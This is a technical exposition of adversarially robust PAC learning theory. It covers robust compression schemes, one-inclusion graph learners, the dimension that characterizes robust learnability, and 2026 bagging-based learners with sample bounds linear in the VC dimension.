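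The second example uses halfspaces through the origin in a space with infinitely many features. The adversary can change all the features except the first p. A robustly correct halfspace can't depend on the features the adversary controls, so the learner can delete them and solve an ordinary problem in p dimensions. The output of a support vector machine depends on at most p + 1 training examples, so it gives a robust compression scheme of that size.

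In both examples, a strong adversary makes the problem easier by ruling out most of the hypotheses. However, Attias and colleagues prove that not every robustly learnable class has a scheme of bounded size.

### A learnable class with no bounded scheme

The counterexample starts from a partial concept class, whose hypotheses may output 0, 1 or "undefined" at each input. One example is the class of linear classifiers that are undefined near their boundary. A sample is realizable if some hypothesis is defined on all its inputs and labels them correctly. The class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis outputs exactly those labels.

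Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran constructed a partial class of VC dimension 1 that has no compression scheme of any bounded size. This can't happen for ordinary classes of finite VC dimension, and a counting argument explains the difference. Given n inputs, a scheme of fixed size k can reconstruct only polynomially many predictors, and each partial hypothesis must agree with one of them wherever it is defined on those inputs. When the VC dimension is finite, Sauer's lemma guarantees that polynomially many predictors are enough for an ordinary class, but the number needed for a partial class can grow faster than any polynomial.

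To turn the partial class into a robust learning problem, Attias and colleagues give each input x a twin x′ and let the adversary exchange the two, so U(x) = U(x′) = {x, x′}. They replace each partial hypothesis c with an ordinary hypothesis g:

| Value of c(x) | g(x) | g(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| undefined | 0 | 1 |

If c is undefined at x, the adversary can make g output either label, so g is not robustly correct at x. Otherwise g outputs c(x) on both twins. A sample of original inputs is therefore robustly realizable in the new class exactly when it is realizable in the partial class. A robust scheme of size k for the new class would also compress every realizable sample of the partial class to size k, so no bounded robust scheme exists.

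It remains to show that the new class is robustly learnable. The learner replaces every twin x′ with x, in the training set and at test time, so both twins always get the same prediction. It then only has to learn the partial class in the ordinary sense. It does this with a one-inclusion graph, a tool that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary classification.

Given n training inputs and one test input, the learner builds a graph whose vertices are the labellings of all n + 1 inputs by partial hypotheses defined on every one of them. An edge joins two labellings that differ at a single input. Before looking at any labels, the learner gives every edge a direction. The training labels then leave at most two candidate vertices, which differ only at the test input. If both exist, the learner predicts the test input's label from the vertex that the edge between them points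 to.

For thresholds on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the graph is the path 000 – 001 – 011 – 111. Suppose all edges point towards 000 and the true labelling is 011. If the test input is 2, the candidates are 001 and 011, and the edge between them points to 001, so the learner wrongly predicts 0. If the test input is 1 or 3, the prediction is correct. In general, the number of test inputs on which the learner errs equals the number of edges that point away from the true labelling.

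A partial class of VC dimension 1 gives a graph without cycles. If there were a cycle, each step around it would change one label, and every changed label would eventually change back. Let a be an input with the shortest stretch between two successive changes of its label. Some other input b has its label change exactly once during that stretch. The labels of a and b therefore go through all four combinations, so the class shatters {a, b}, which contradicts VC dimension 1.

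A graph without cycles is a set of separate trees. The learner picks a root in each tree and points every edge towards it, so at most one edge leaves any vertex. (Attias and colleagues direct the edges "downwards" from the root, which would limit the incoming edges instead.) Since the n + 1 inputs are independent draws, each is equally likely to be the test input, so the expected robust risk is at most 1/(n + 1). By Markov's inequality, 199 training examples give a robust risk of at most 10% with probability at least 95%.

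This result is compatible with the O(d·d*) scheme because the new class has infinite VC dimension. If d were finite, d* would be too, and the general construction would give a bounded scheme. The failure doesn't require large perturbation sets, since each set here has only two members.

The class does have a robust compression scheme whose size grows in proportion to log m, where m is the number of training examples. Eight examples are enough for an expected robust risk of at most 1/9, so by Markov's inequality the risk is at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Boosting over whole examples then compresses a million training examples to 5,320.

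### The dimension that characterizes robust learning

The one-inclusion argument is easy for the twins because the learner can tell which pair each test input came from. In general, a perturbed input z may have come from any of several original inputs, and the learner doesn't see which one was drawn from D. The averaging argument fails because the training inputs are independent draws from D, while the adversary chooses z. Two perturbations of the same x can also lead to different graphs and different predictions.

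Montasser and colleagues solved this problem in 2022 with a single graph that doesn't depend on the training set or the test input. In their global one-inclusion graph, each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples on which some hypothesis in H is robustly correct. An edge joins two datasets if they differ in just one example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and their perturbation sets share a point z. Each edge is marked with such a point.

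To classify z, the learner separately adds each possible parent of z, with each label, to its n − 1 training examples and keeps the resulting datasets that are vertices. If datasets with both labels remain, the directions of the edges named z determine the prediction. The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. If every dataset has an adversarial out-degree of at most r, the learner's expected robust risk is at most r/n.

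When H contains all functions and the adversary can make any change, all examples in a dataset must have the same label. If n is at least 2, changing just one label would violate this requirement, so the graph has no edges, and one training example gives zero robust risk.

Directing the edges in the best way gives a nearly optimal learner. To prove this, Montasser and colleagues use an arbitrary learner A to direct the edges. For two datasets that differ in one example, A trains on a random selection of the examples they share. Its prediction at z can be right for only one of the two datasets, so the edge between them can point to the one for which A is right more often. If A has a low error rate, the out-degrees are therefore low. As a result, the graph learner, given 2n − 1 examples, has a worst-case expected robust risk of at most four times the best that any learner can guarantee with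 n examples.

The dimension D_U(H) is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has the following property: however we direct its edges, some dataset has an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. H is robustly learnable if and only if D_U(H) is finite. In the realizable setting, the sample complexity is at least of order D_U(H)/ε and at most of order

(D_U(H)/ε) · log²(D_U(H)/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ).

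The upper bound comes from boosting the graph learner, which also gives every robustly learnable class a compression scheme of size O(D_U(H)·log m). The twin construction shows that, for some classes, the size must depend on m. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D_U(H) is O(d) for classes of finite VC dimension d, and the linear sample bounds of 2026 confirmed this.

The graph learner also uses information that the compression scheme does not. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it knows the perturbation sets of the training examples but not the rest of U. Inflating and compressing is local, and so is adversarial training. Suppose that, in the earlier pairs of inputs (n, 1), with label 1, and (n, −1), with label 0, the adversary can move only one member of each pair to the midpoint, and that H contains every labelling of the midpoints. A learner that knows U can label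 each midpoint correctly without any training data. A local learner with m examples from 3m pairs must guess the labels of at least two thirds of the midpoints, and each wrong guess lets the adversary cause an error on one of the pair's two inputs, so the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/6.

### Why robust shattering gives only a lower bound

D_U(H) is difficult to compute because its definition covers every way of directing the edges. The robust shattering dimension, which Montasser and colleagues proposed in 2019, is simpler. H robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_k if we can find two inputs for each zᵢ, one assigned label 0 and the other label 1, that meet two conditions. Both inputs can be perturbed into zᵢ, and however we choose one input from each pair, some hypothesis in H gives every perturbation of each chosen input that input's label. The dimension is the largest k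 for which H robustly shatters some k points.

The robust shattering dimension is never larger than d, because H must also shatter the points zᵢ in the ordinary sense. It gives a lower bound on the sample complexity because a distribution can contain one of the two inputs for each i. If the learner hasn't seen which one occurs, the adversary can present zᵢ, and the learner has to guess. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* leaves open whether a finite robust shattering dimension is also enough for learning.

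The difficulty is that robust shattering detects only cubes in the global graph. Points that H robustly shatters produce a cube in which every combination of the chosen examples is a vertex. But a set of datasets can have a neighbour for every example without forming a cube.

For instance, take four inputs a₁, …, a₄ arranged in a ring, where only neighbours have overlapping perturbation sets, and another ring b₁, …, b₄. In each ring, the labels alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose each hypothesis is robustly correct on only one a and one b, and the possible pairs are

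a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₂, a₂b₃, a₃b₃, a₃b₄, a₄b₄, a₄b₁.

Each pair is joined to the next, and the last to the first, so every pair has one neighbour with a different a and one with a different b. Robustly shattering two points would require all four combinations of some two a's and two b's, and the list never contains all four. The robust shattering dimension is therefore 1, although both examples in every dataset have a neighbour.

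Montasser and colleagues conjecture that for other classes, D_U(H) can be arbitrarily large while the robust shattering dimension stays bounded. They point to classification with many labels, where a similar dimension based on cubes, the Natarajan dimension, fails to characterize learnability. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) describes the conjecture as unresolved. The paper also proves a related separation for learners that must be computable. Such a learner can exist only if a computable version of the robust shattering dimension is finite, but finiteness doesn't guarantee that one exists.

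## Does robust learning need as many examples as the compression bound says?

The compression bound asks for about d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and d* can be exponential in d. Two preprints from 2026 prove that far fewer are enough. Montasser, in August, and Hanneke and Shaeiri, in September, each found a learner that needs only order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable setting, for every class of VC dimension d and every perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri also reach order

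(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

in the agnostic setting. With d = 10, d* = 2,047 and ε = 0.05, the term d/ε is 200, where the first term of the compression bound was about 5.3 million (both without constants).

No learner can beat these rates by more than a constant factor for all perturbation maps, because one of the maps is U(x) = {x}. Under that map, robust learning is ordinary classification, which already requires this many examples in the worst case. For a particular map, fewer may be enough, and bagging may be a poor choice. Bagging is a local learner because RERM uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that local learners can be far from optimal for some classes and maps.

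Before 2026, a rate linear in d was known only for an easier task. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022), the learner receives both the training set and the test examples, which may already be perturbed, and its performance is measured against a more restrictive benchmark than the best robust risk in H.

Two different proofs support the realizable rate, one by Montasser and one by Hanneke and Shaeiri, who write that they had their results before Montasser's preprint appeared. Only Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the agnostic rate without extra logarithms. Both papers disclose that their authors developed ideas with the help of language models. Hanneke and Shaeiri's realizable proof is short enough to check by hand.

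### A vote over every subset

In 2016, Hanneke found the first learner with the optimal rate for ordinary classification, using a structured family of subsamples. Larsen then proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that plain bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal.

Hanneke and Shaeiri run RERM on every subset A of the m training examples, including the empty one. The learner predicts by majority vote over the resulting 2^m hypotheses h_A, outputting 1 in a tie. They call the method binomial bagging. Picking a subset uniformly at random is the same as keeping each example independently with probability 1/2, so the size of the subset has a binomial distribution. RERM must be deterministic, and its output must not depend on the order of the examples.

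The class of 1,001 hypotheses from the boosting example illustrates the effect of the vote. The hypothesis hᵢ outputs 0 only at the point 3i + 0.5, and RERM returns the lowest-numbered hypothesis that makes no robust error on the data it is given. The training set is the points 3, 6, …, 3,000, all with label 1. We delete the i-th example, train on the other 999, and test the result on the deleted example.

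A single run of RERM fails this test for every i. The 999 remaining examples rule out all of the first 1,000 hypotheses except hᵢ, so RERM returns hᵢ, and the adversary can move the deleted example from 3i to 3i + 0.5.

In the vote, RERM returns hᵢ only on subsets that contain all of the first i − 1 examples. These are all the subsets for i = 1, half of them for i = 2, a quarter for i = 3, and so on. When the deleted example is the second or a later one, at most half of the votes are wrong at any of its perturbations, and a tie gives the correct label 1. The vote therefore fails only one of the 1,000 tests.

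### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the vote fails at most 60d of these tests. This holds for every perturbation map and every training set size, as long as some hypothesis in H has zero empirical robust risk.

A training example is hard if the vote built from the other examples makes a robust error on it. Let q be the number of hard examples. For each hard example (xᵢ, yᵢ), we choose one perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which that vote is wrong and call zᵢ the example's witness.

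We first count errors at the witnesses. When we delete the i-th example, the voters are the hypotheses from the 2^(m−1) subsets that omit it. Their vote is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of them, and hence at least a quarter of all 2^m hypotheses, are wrong there. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so on average over the subsets A, h_A is wrong at q/4 or more of them.

Let g be the fraction of subsets whose hypothesis is wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. Those hypotheses make at most q errors each, and the others make fewer than q/5, so

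q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

The second step is to limit how many subsets can produce the same errors. Each witness has one fixed label, so H produces exactly as many patterns of errors on the witnesses as patterns of labels. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns if q is at least d. (If q is smaller than d, there is nothing to prove.) At least 1/16 of the subsets produce a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern of this kind comes from at least a fraction

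1 / (16·(eq/d)^d)

of all subsets.

But RERM is correct on every perturbation of the examples it trains on. If h_A is wrong at zᵢ, then A must omit the i-th example. Every subset that produces the pattern therefore omits the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so. Comparing the two fractions gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality fails there and for every larger q. There are therefore fewer than 60d hard examples. For d = 1, the exact form of Sauer's lemma lowers the limit to 48.

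The proof uses only one witness from the perturbation set of each hard example, so the size of these sets doesn't matter. The same counting argument would not work for a single run of RERM, because deleting a different example gives a different hypothesis, and in the class of 1,001 hypotheses only one hypothesis misclassifies each witness. With bagging, the proof can compare the same 2^m hypotheses at every witness.

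If we draw m + 1 examples independently, each is equally likely to be the one the learner doesn't see. The vote trained on m examples therefore has an expected robust risk of at most

60d / (m + 1).

For d = 1, about 1,200 examples bring this down to 5%. The constants in the compression proof are far larger.

### From an average to high probability

Markov's inequality turns a bound on the expected risk into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but it multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/δ. Both 2026 papers avoid this factor with a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced for ordinary classification in 2023.

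The learner builds a separate vote f_t from the first t training examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1. It returns the majority vote of all these votes. The example in position t + 1 serves as a test of f_t, and the proof looks at the test results in two directions:

- Forwards, the example in position t + 1 is independent of f_t. The probability that f_t fails the test is therefore its robust risk.
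- Backwards, suppose we know which t + 1 examples came first but not their order. Each is equally likely to be the last, so f_t fails with probability at most 60d/(t + 1), by the leave-one-out bound.

The probabilities in the second item add up to at most about 60d·ln 4, or 83d, however large m is. Martingale concentration inequalities, which allow each test to depend on the earlier ones, then connect the two directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risks of all the votes f_t add up to order d + log(1/δ). There are about 3m/4 votes, so their average robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

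If the final majority vote errs at some perturbation, at least half of the f_t err there too. The vote's robust risk is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the f_t, which gives the realizable bound.

### A learned threshold for the agnostic case

If no hypothesis in H is perfectly robust, a majority vote can have twice the robust risk of its voters. For each example, let p be the largest share of voters that are wrong at any one perturbation. Suppose p is just over 1/2 on 40% of the examples and 0 on the rest. The average of p is then about 20%, but the majority vote has a robust risk of 40%.

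Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of voters that output 1, which they call the score, and choose the cutoff from data. Suppose the learner outputs 1 wherever the score is at least u, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An example with label 0 is vulnerable if u is at most the highest score in its perturbation set, which has probability p. An example with label 1 is vulnerable if u is above the lowest score in its perturbation set, which again has probability p. Averaged over all cutoffs, the robust risk equals the average of p over examples, so at least one cutoff has a robust risk no higher than that average.

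The learner splits the training set into three equal parts. It averages the scores computed from prefixes that contain the first part and a growing piece of the second, then uses the third part to pick the cutoff with the lowest empirical robust risk. Picking the cutoff takes few examples because only one number per example matters, which is the highest score in U(x) for label 0 or the lowest for label 1. The problem is then to learn a threshold on a line, and the class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1.

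It remains to bound the average of p, and this again works by leaving out one example at a time. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any hypothesis in H makes on the training set, and pick a random subset A. A hypothesis with r errors has r/2 of them in A on average, and h_A does at least as well on A, so h_A makes at most r/2 expected errors at the witnesses of the kept examples. At the witnesses of the omitted examples, its expected number of errors is half the sum of the p's. The witnesses are fixed points, so a standard VC bound applies: the errors on the omitted and kept halves differ by at most order √(dm) in expectation. Therefore

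sum of the p's ≤ r + O(√(dm)).

Dividing by m shows that the average of p exceeds the best empirical robust risk by at most order √(d/m), which is below ε once m is of order d/ε².

Hanneke and Shaeiri sharpen this by ignoring a small amount of p on each example in the analysis. If R* is the best robust risk in H, the final predictor's robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

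for a constant C. When R* is zero, this is the realizable bound. When R* is small, the cost lies in between. For R* = ε = 0.01, the learner needs on the order of 100·(d + log(1/δ)) examples, where the general agnostic rate would ask for 10,000·(d + log(1/δ)).

Montasser instead feeds his realizable learner into the 2019 agnostic reduction. The excess over R* is then of order

√( (d·log² m + log(1/δ)) / m ).

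The squared logarithm is about 85 at m = 10,000.

### Few RERM outputs fail at the same perturbation

Montasser's realizable proof starts from the distribution of all the hypotheses RERM could return. A single output can have a constant expected robust risk however many examples it gets, as in the hard class with private points. But its failures are at different perturbations for different training sets. For an example (x, y), let a(x, y) be the largest probability, over the draw of m training examples, that RERM's output is wrong at any one perturbation of x. Montasser proves that the average of a² over fresh examples is at most

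c·d/m

for some constant c.

Suppose that before drawing any training set, we fix a rule φ that picks one perturbation φ(x) for each input x. If the adversary had to follow this rule, the problem would be ordinary classification. Each hypothesis in H errs at φ(x) on some set of examples, and these sets form a class of VC dimension at most d. RERM's output never errs at φ(x) for a training example. Recent work on ordinary classification then gives the bound c·d/m for the average squared probability of an error at φ(x).

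This holds for every rule φ, including the one that picks the perturbation at which RERM's output is most likely to be wrong. That rule depends on the distribution of training sets, but not on the particular training set drawn. An adversary facing a single hypothesis can choose the perturbation after seeing it, and no rule fixed in advance describes that choice.

Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction c·d/(θ²·m) of examples have a perturbation at which RERM fails with probability θ or more. Voting is reliable on the remaining examples if θ is well below 1/2.

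The learner has only one training set, so it can't sample from this distribution of hypotheses directly. Instead, it draws bootstrap samples, which are the same size as the training set but drawn from it with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are missing. Montasser applies his lemma with the training set as the distribution and again leaves out one example at a time.

Suppose at least half of the bootstrap samples that miss a given example lead to a hypothesis that is wrong at some fixed perturbation of it. A bootstrap sample misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, so at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of all bootstrap samples lead to an error at that perturbation. By the lemma, this can be true of only O(d) training examples. So the bagged vote makes O(d) leave-one-out errors, the same order as in Hanneke and Shaeiri's count. Averaging over prefixes again gives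 the high-probability bound.

### Where the dual dimension went

Voting over all 2^m subsets is impractical, and so is voting over all bootstrap samples. Both papers replace the full vote with a random sample of voters, using the thinning argument from the compression scheme. Montasser proves that more than 3/4 of the voters are correct at every perturbation on all but a fraction of order (d + log(1/δ))/m of examples. A random sample of O(d* + log(1/δ)) voters estimates every share of correct voters to within 1/8, so more than 5/8 of the sampled voters are correct on those examples, which is still a majority.

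Bagging and compression both end with about d* voters. Compression stores O(d) examples for each voter, so d* multiplies the sample size. The leave-one-out argument used for bagging doesn't limit how many training examples the vote depends on. It applies to the full vote of 2^m voters, and the randomly sampled voters only have to approximate that vote closely. In bagging, a larger d* therefore means more calls to RERM on the same training set.

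### Fewer than d* calls are not enough

Montasser also proves that a learner cannot avoid these calls if it knows U but can access H only through RERM. The learner may pass any data to RERM and evaluate the returned hypotheses at any point. For every d and every sample size m, there is a collection of classes, each with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, with the following property. For any learner that makes fewer than d* calls, there are a class in the collection and a robustly realizable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

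For d = 1, d* is 3, so the learner has two calls. Suppose they return h₁ and h₂, but only some other hypothesis, the target, has zero robust risk. The construction contains two points like these:

| Point | Output of h₁ | Output of h₂ | Output of every other hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the two returned hypotheses gives u and v the same label, although the target labels them differently. The adversary can present u when the true label is 1 and v when it is 0. A third hypothesis would separate the two points.

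The inputs come in many blocks, each containing a copy of every such point in a random order. The training examples come from at most m blocks and reveal almost nothing about the order in the rest. On a new block, the learner doesn't know which of the two points is u. The true label and the order of the points give four equally likely cases, and any fixed pair of predictions is wrong in two of them. After accounting for the little information that the choice of returned hypotheses might leak, Montasser finds that the learner's expected robust risk is above 0.49.

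In general, up to 2^d − 1 hypotheses can be exceptions at each point, meaning that they disagree with all the others there. With d* − 1 = 2·(2^d − 1) returned hypotheses, the construction can make half of them exceptions at u and the other half exceptions at v, so each hypothesis gives u and v the same label. This is impossible with one more hypothesis.

Giving the learner more data doesn't avoid the problem, because the construction adds hypotheses and blocks as m increases. Many hypotheses still fit the training set, and the target is very unlikely to be among the few that RERM returns. But the theorem concerns classes with the largest possible dual dimension d*, and for halfspaces d* is only of order d. A learner that uses the structure of H may also need fewer calls to RERM, or none.

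Ordinary classification has no such barrier. According to Montasser, later work reduced the number of calls to an ordinary empirical risk minimizer from the O(log m) in Larsen's analysis to three. The barrier also differs from the one Montasser and colleagues found in 2020 for learners with access only to an ordinary learning algorithm, because the number of RERM calls in bagging doesn't depend on the number of perturbations.

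### The old learner and the new ones

The table leaves out constant factors. For binomial bagging, it gives the version with randomly sampled subsets.

| | Inflating and compressing (2019) | Bootstrap bagging (2026) | Binomial bagging (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, realizable | (d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Examples, agnostic | (d·d*·log(d·d*)/ε²)·log²(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε² | (d/ε²)·log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε² | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
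| RERM calls, realizable | m^d | d* + log(1/δ) | m·(d* + log(m/δ)) |
| Other computation, realizable | m^(d·d*) | d*·m | sampling subsets and counting votes |
| Order of the calls, realizable | boosting rounds in sequence | all in parallel | all in parallel |

Binomial bagging makes more calls because it samples voters separately for each prefix, while bootstrap bagging picks a random prefix for each voter.

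For a class with d = 10, d* = 2,047 and 10,000 training examples, bootstrap bagging takes about 2,000 calls to RERM and 20 million further steps, again ignoring constants, compared with 10^40 calls for the 2019 learner. This settles the question Montasser and colleagues left open in 2019 of whether polynomially many calls could be enough.

RERM may still be intractable. Montasser uses bagging to turn an efficient algorithm for RERM into an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting, provided d* isn't too large. In the agnostic setting, the learner must also evaluate the robust loss efficiently, because the reduction reweights whole examples.

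The linear bound also improves several results for special settings:

- **Tolerance.** Bagging needs order d/ε examples with no tolerance at all, which removes the factor log d + Δ·log(1 + 1/γ) from the best earlier bound for balls in Δ dimensions. For million-pixel images and γ = 1, that factor is about 700,000. The earlier learner does have the advantage of calling RERM only once.
- **Finite perturbation sets.** For sets with at most K members, bagging removes the factor log K from the sample bound for a single call to RERM, but it takes O(d*) calls and gives up properness.
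- **Attack procedures.** When the learner can reach U only through a perfect attack, bagging lowers the number of attacks from exponential in d and d* to a polynomial in d and d* times the Littlestone dimension L. The factor L remains because the learner still uses an online algorithm to imitate RERM.

### Robustness can still cost more on particular data

A 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues seems to contradict the 2026 bounds. They studied data from two spherical Gaussian clouds in Δ dimensions, one for each label. According to Montasser and colleagues, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning on these distributions, but robust learning needs at least on the order of √Δ/log Δ.

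The 2026 bounds compare the worst distribution for robust learning with the worst distribution for ordinary learning, but the Gaussian clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning. Linear separators in Δ dimensions have VC dimension Δ + 1, so in the worst case even ordinary learning with this class takes a number of examples proportional to Δ. Robustness can therefore raise the number of examples needed on the Gaussian data from a constant to √Δ/log Δ without exceeding the worst-case rate. For Δ = 10,000, √Δ/log Δ is about 11.

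Likewise, a gap between an image classifier's robust and ordinary test error on a particular data set is compatible with the linear bounds, especially if the classifier comes from a single run of adversarial training, which corresponds to a single call to RERM.

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether adversarially training many networks on random halves of the data and letting them vote could improve robustness on new data or reduce the overfitting seen in long adversarial training. They leave this open, and neither 2026 paper reports experiments. The proof for the realizable case requires every voter to be correct on all perturbations of its own training examples. Adversarial training doesn't ensure this, because its attacks can miss perturbations. The limit of 60d errors is also uninformative for a network whose VC dimension exceeds the number of training images.
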